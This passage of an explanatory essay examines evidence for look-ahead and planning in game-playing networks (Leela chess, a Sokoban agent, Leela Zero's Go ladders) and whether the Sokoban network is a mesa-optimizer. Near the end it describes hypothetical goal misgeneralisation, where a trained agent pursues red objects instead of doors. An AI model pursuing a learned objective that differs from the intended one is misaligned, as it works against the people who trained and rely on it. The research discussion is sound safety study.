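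The network might also generate one proposal and check it. In the chess example, researchers could add a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the check. A network that checks its proposal should then reject the knight move and play another. If disturbing the continuation of this second move has no effect, the network probably chose it as a fallback without looking ahead. Improving the fallback should also not affect whether the network rejects the knight move, whereas if the network compared the two lines, its choice would depend on both. Checking a single proposal meets the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning, but it is a borderline case of search because the network considers only one plan.

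A fourth explanation is that the network recognised a familiar arrangement of pieces and retrieved the whole line from memory. The bishop on h6 is a poor test of this, because the network may have learned that exception in training too. Researchers would need refutations that rarely occur in the training games. They could also check timing, since a retrieved line might appear all at once, while a computed line should develop move by move.

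The Sokoban network's success on larger boards is evidence that it does not retrieve whole routes. It trained only on 10 by 10 boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage, which works only at that size, with probes, and the network solved a 13 by 17 level. In their 2025 study of path channels, they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which helped the network keep longer routes stable, and it solved a 40 by 40 level. Memorised routes would be of little use on a board that size, but local rules for extending a route still apply.

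Finally, the line may be a forecast that the network makes after choosing its move. It might choose the knight move for some other reason, then predict what follows to estimate its winning chances. Researchers can test this by disturbing the later moves and seeing whether the choice changes. In Leela's single-line puzzles it often does, so the line there is not merely a forecast. If changing the choice also changes the predicted line, the line could be a forecast, but the network could also be computing a new line for each move it considers.

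A failed intervention can make it seem that a representation doesn't affect an agent's actions when it does. The 2024 Sokoban probe for the agent's own movements predicted them fairly well (F1 score of 72.3%), but edits based on it produced the intended action only 7.1% of the time on average. The represented path therefore seemed to predict the agent's actions without influencing them. Later, editing the path channels directly worked much more often. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the channels for the agent's movements affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box, and that their test included steps when it was.

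More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A network could retrieve a proposal by pattern matching and then check it, so evidence for one process does not rule out the others.

### Two lines without a comparison

A network can also represent several lines without searching. It might choose between them at random, by a fixed bias, or by taking whichever it finished first.

The Sokoban network seems to choose a route partly by how soon it connects to the target, which is why it usually prefers shorter routes. In an experiment that removed this advantage, researchers wrote most of two routes into the network's memory. The network kept the longer one, although the six extra pushes alone would lower the agent's score by 0.6 points. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the strength of the path channels does not account for a route's length.

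However, an agent that chooses the route that connects first may still be searching. Breadth-first search also finds a shortest path by reaching the goal along it first, without adding up the length of each path. The agent could therefore be comparing route lengths efficiently, even though this method fails when researchers give one route a head start.

A better test of evaluation would use a short route with a bad consequence. If pushing a box along that route seals off another box, a network that evaluates consequences should reject the route even though it connects first. Bush and colleagues saw something like this when the network replaced a short route that would have blocked the agent's way. In that example the routes appeared one after the other, so the evidence for evaluation and the evidence for simultaneous rivals come from different levels. The evidence would be stronger if both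 appeared in the same level, with the bad consequence weakening the short route while the longer one is still active.

### Ladders in Go

A ladder in Go is an example of looking far ahead with almost no alternatives to compare. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 board, and a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the group only one empty point. The defender avoids capture by adding a stone there, the attacker again leaves one empty point, and the chase continues diagonally across the board. The attacker captures the whole group if the chase reaches the edge, but the group can escape if one of the defender's other stones, called a ladder breaker, is in the way.

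The result of a ladder in Go can decide a game, but neither player has much choice of moves along the way. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread about the Go program Leela Zero, xela notes that reading a ladder can take about 60 moves. The thread distinguishes between playing these moves out in the external search and seeing the result "at a glance" in the network's policy.

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) examines how Leela Zero's network handles ladders in a single pass. Many Go programs have used separate code to work out ladders, but this network receives only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is. Du created 50 pairs of boards that differed in whether a single stone blocked the ladder. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the probability the network gave to the move that continues the ladder was 39.7% without the blocking stone and 3.4% with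 it.

Du then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the boards without one. Most of the effect came from channel 118 of the network's 256, in the first five of its 40 layers. Copying this channel alone reproduced 79.9% of the difference in log probability, enough to lower the move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel reproduced 15.7%.

The network computed the ladder's outcome about as early as possible. Information can travel at most two squares per layer, so in one example it needed at least four layers to get from the breaker to the ladder move. By then, channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards.

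This speed makes it unlikely that the network plays the ladder out move by move. A ladder advances one square diagonally every four moves, so it takes about 30 moves to cover the seven or eight squares that information can cross in four layers. The network would have to compute about eight moves per layer. It could more easily detect whether one of the defender's stones lies along the diagonal. The behaviour of channel 118 supports this explanation. When Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely, but the channel stayed almost the same. The channel seems to detect the obstacle, while other parts of the network detect the ladder.

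The network can therefore predict the result of a 30-move sequence without necessarily representing the moves. Du used only two starting lengths because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less accurately. Du suggests that longer ladders are rare in training because players seldom play them out. A general procedure for following the moves should depend less on familiar lengths, so success on these ladders is limited evidence of look-ahead.

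Two researchers who worked with Du found similar early channels for ladders running in other directions. Research on look-ahead has since mostly moved to chess and Sokoban, and no study appears to have traced how a Go network reads a ladder from start to finish. A reader of Du's post pointed to other positions where Leela Zero misjudges whether a large group is close to capture, and argued that the network has learned many heuristics that almost always work. An attack on another Go program, KataGo, exploits a similar weakness by capturing a large circular group that the program wrongly evaluates as safe. The attack also works to some extent against Leela Zero.

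Ladders in Go show why the number of lines is a poor measure of look-ahead. A hand-written ladder reader can follow one forced line to the edge of the board and report whether it succeeds. This requires working out a long series of consequences, but the program would not qualify as search under the 2024 definition because it has no competing plans. Alternatives are compared only when a player uses the program's answer to choose between starting the ladder and playing elsewhere.

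### Whether the Sokoban network is an optimizer

These distinctions matter because Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with the goals a trained network might acquire. They call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it is itself an optimizer. Its internal objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red objects instead. In a maze with blue doors, it could navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

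Behaviour alone cannot show that a system is an optimizer in this sense. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search for a good design took place in its designer's mind. Similarly, training can search for good parameters and produce a network that does no searching itself.

Researchers at FAR AI called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing outside the box* (2024), mainly because it solved more levels when it had extra time to compute. A reader objected that the network might use the time to extract more complex features from the board, much as a deeper network would, without considering possible plans. In their paper that year, the researchers leaned towards the view that the network did not search.

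The 2025 paper makes a stronger case because it describes how the network builds, removes and selects routes. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strength of each path channel works somewhat like an estimate of the value of moving in the channel's direction, with targets raising it and obstacles lowering it. On this basis, they conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They consider the missing cost per step a harmless difference between the network's values and its training reward.

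The mechanism largely answers the objection about extra time, since the network uses the additional ticks to extend and revise routes. It is less clear that the network has an explicit objective. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk about the same research, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe what they found as "sort of a value function". If the preference for short routes comes from how fast routes grow, the network never scores them for length. The missing step cost might then mean that the network has a slightly different objective, as the paper suggests, or that part of its apparent objective is only a by-product of how it builds routes.

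Another objection is that the network may be too limited to tell us much about more capable optimizers. The post about the maze network calls it "technically a learned optimizer", but says it can pursue only a very narrow range of goals. A reader of *Pacing outside the box* questioned whether the Sokoban network would behave like an agent that consistently maximises some quantity. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* proposes a middle category of networks whose heuristics approximate parts of optimization without running a clean search algorithm.

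The Sokoban network fits Bush and colleagues' definition of planning well. It also meets much of the 2024 definition of search, because it can develop rival routes and select one, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. The claim that it is an optimizer in the original sense is the least secure, because it depends on finding an explicit objective that the network uses to choose between plans.

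Researchers could test this by moving the network's signal for a target to another square while leaving the board unchanged. Routes should then grow towards that square. This would show that the network plans towards a goal it represents, but the maze network might pass a similar test. To show that the network also ranks outcomes, researchers could strengthen the signal for one of two reachable targets. If the network then chose that target even when its route took longer to connect, the signal would be acting as a value and not just as a place for routes to start.

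Finding only one plan at a time in a network would not rule out the risk of unwanted goals. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to pursue a coherent objective, but acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An agent that retrieves one familiar plan at a time could still head reliably for red objects instead of doors. Researchers would therefore still need to test which goals the network's plans serve.
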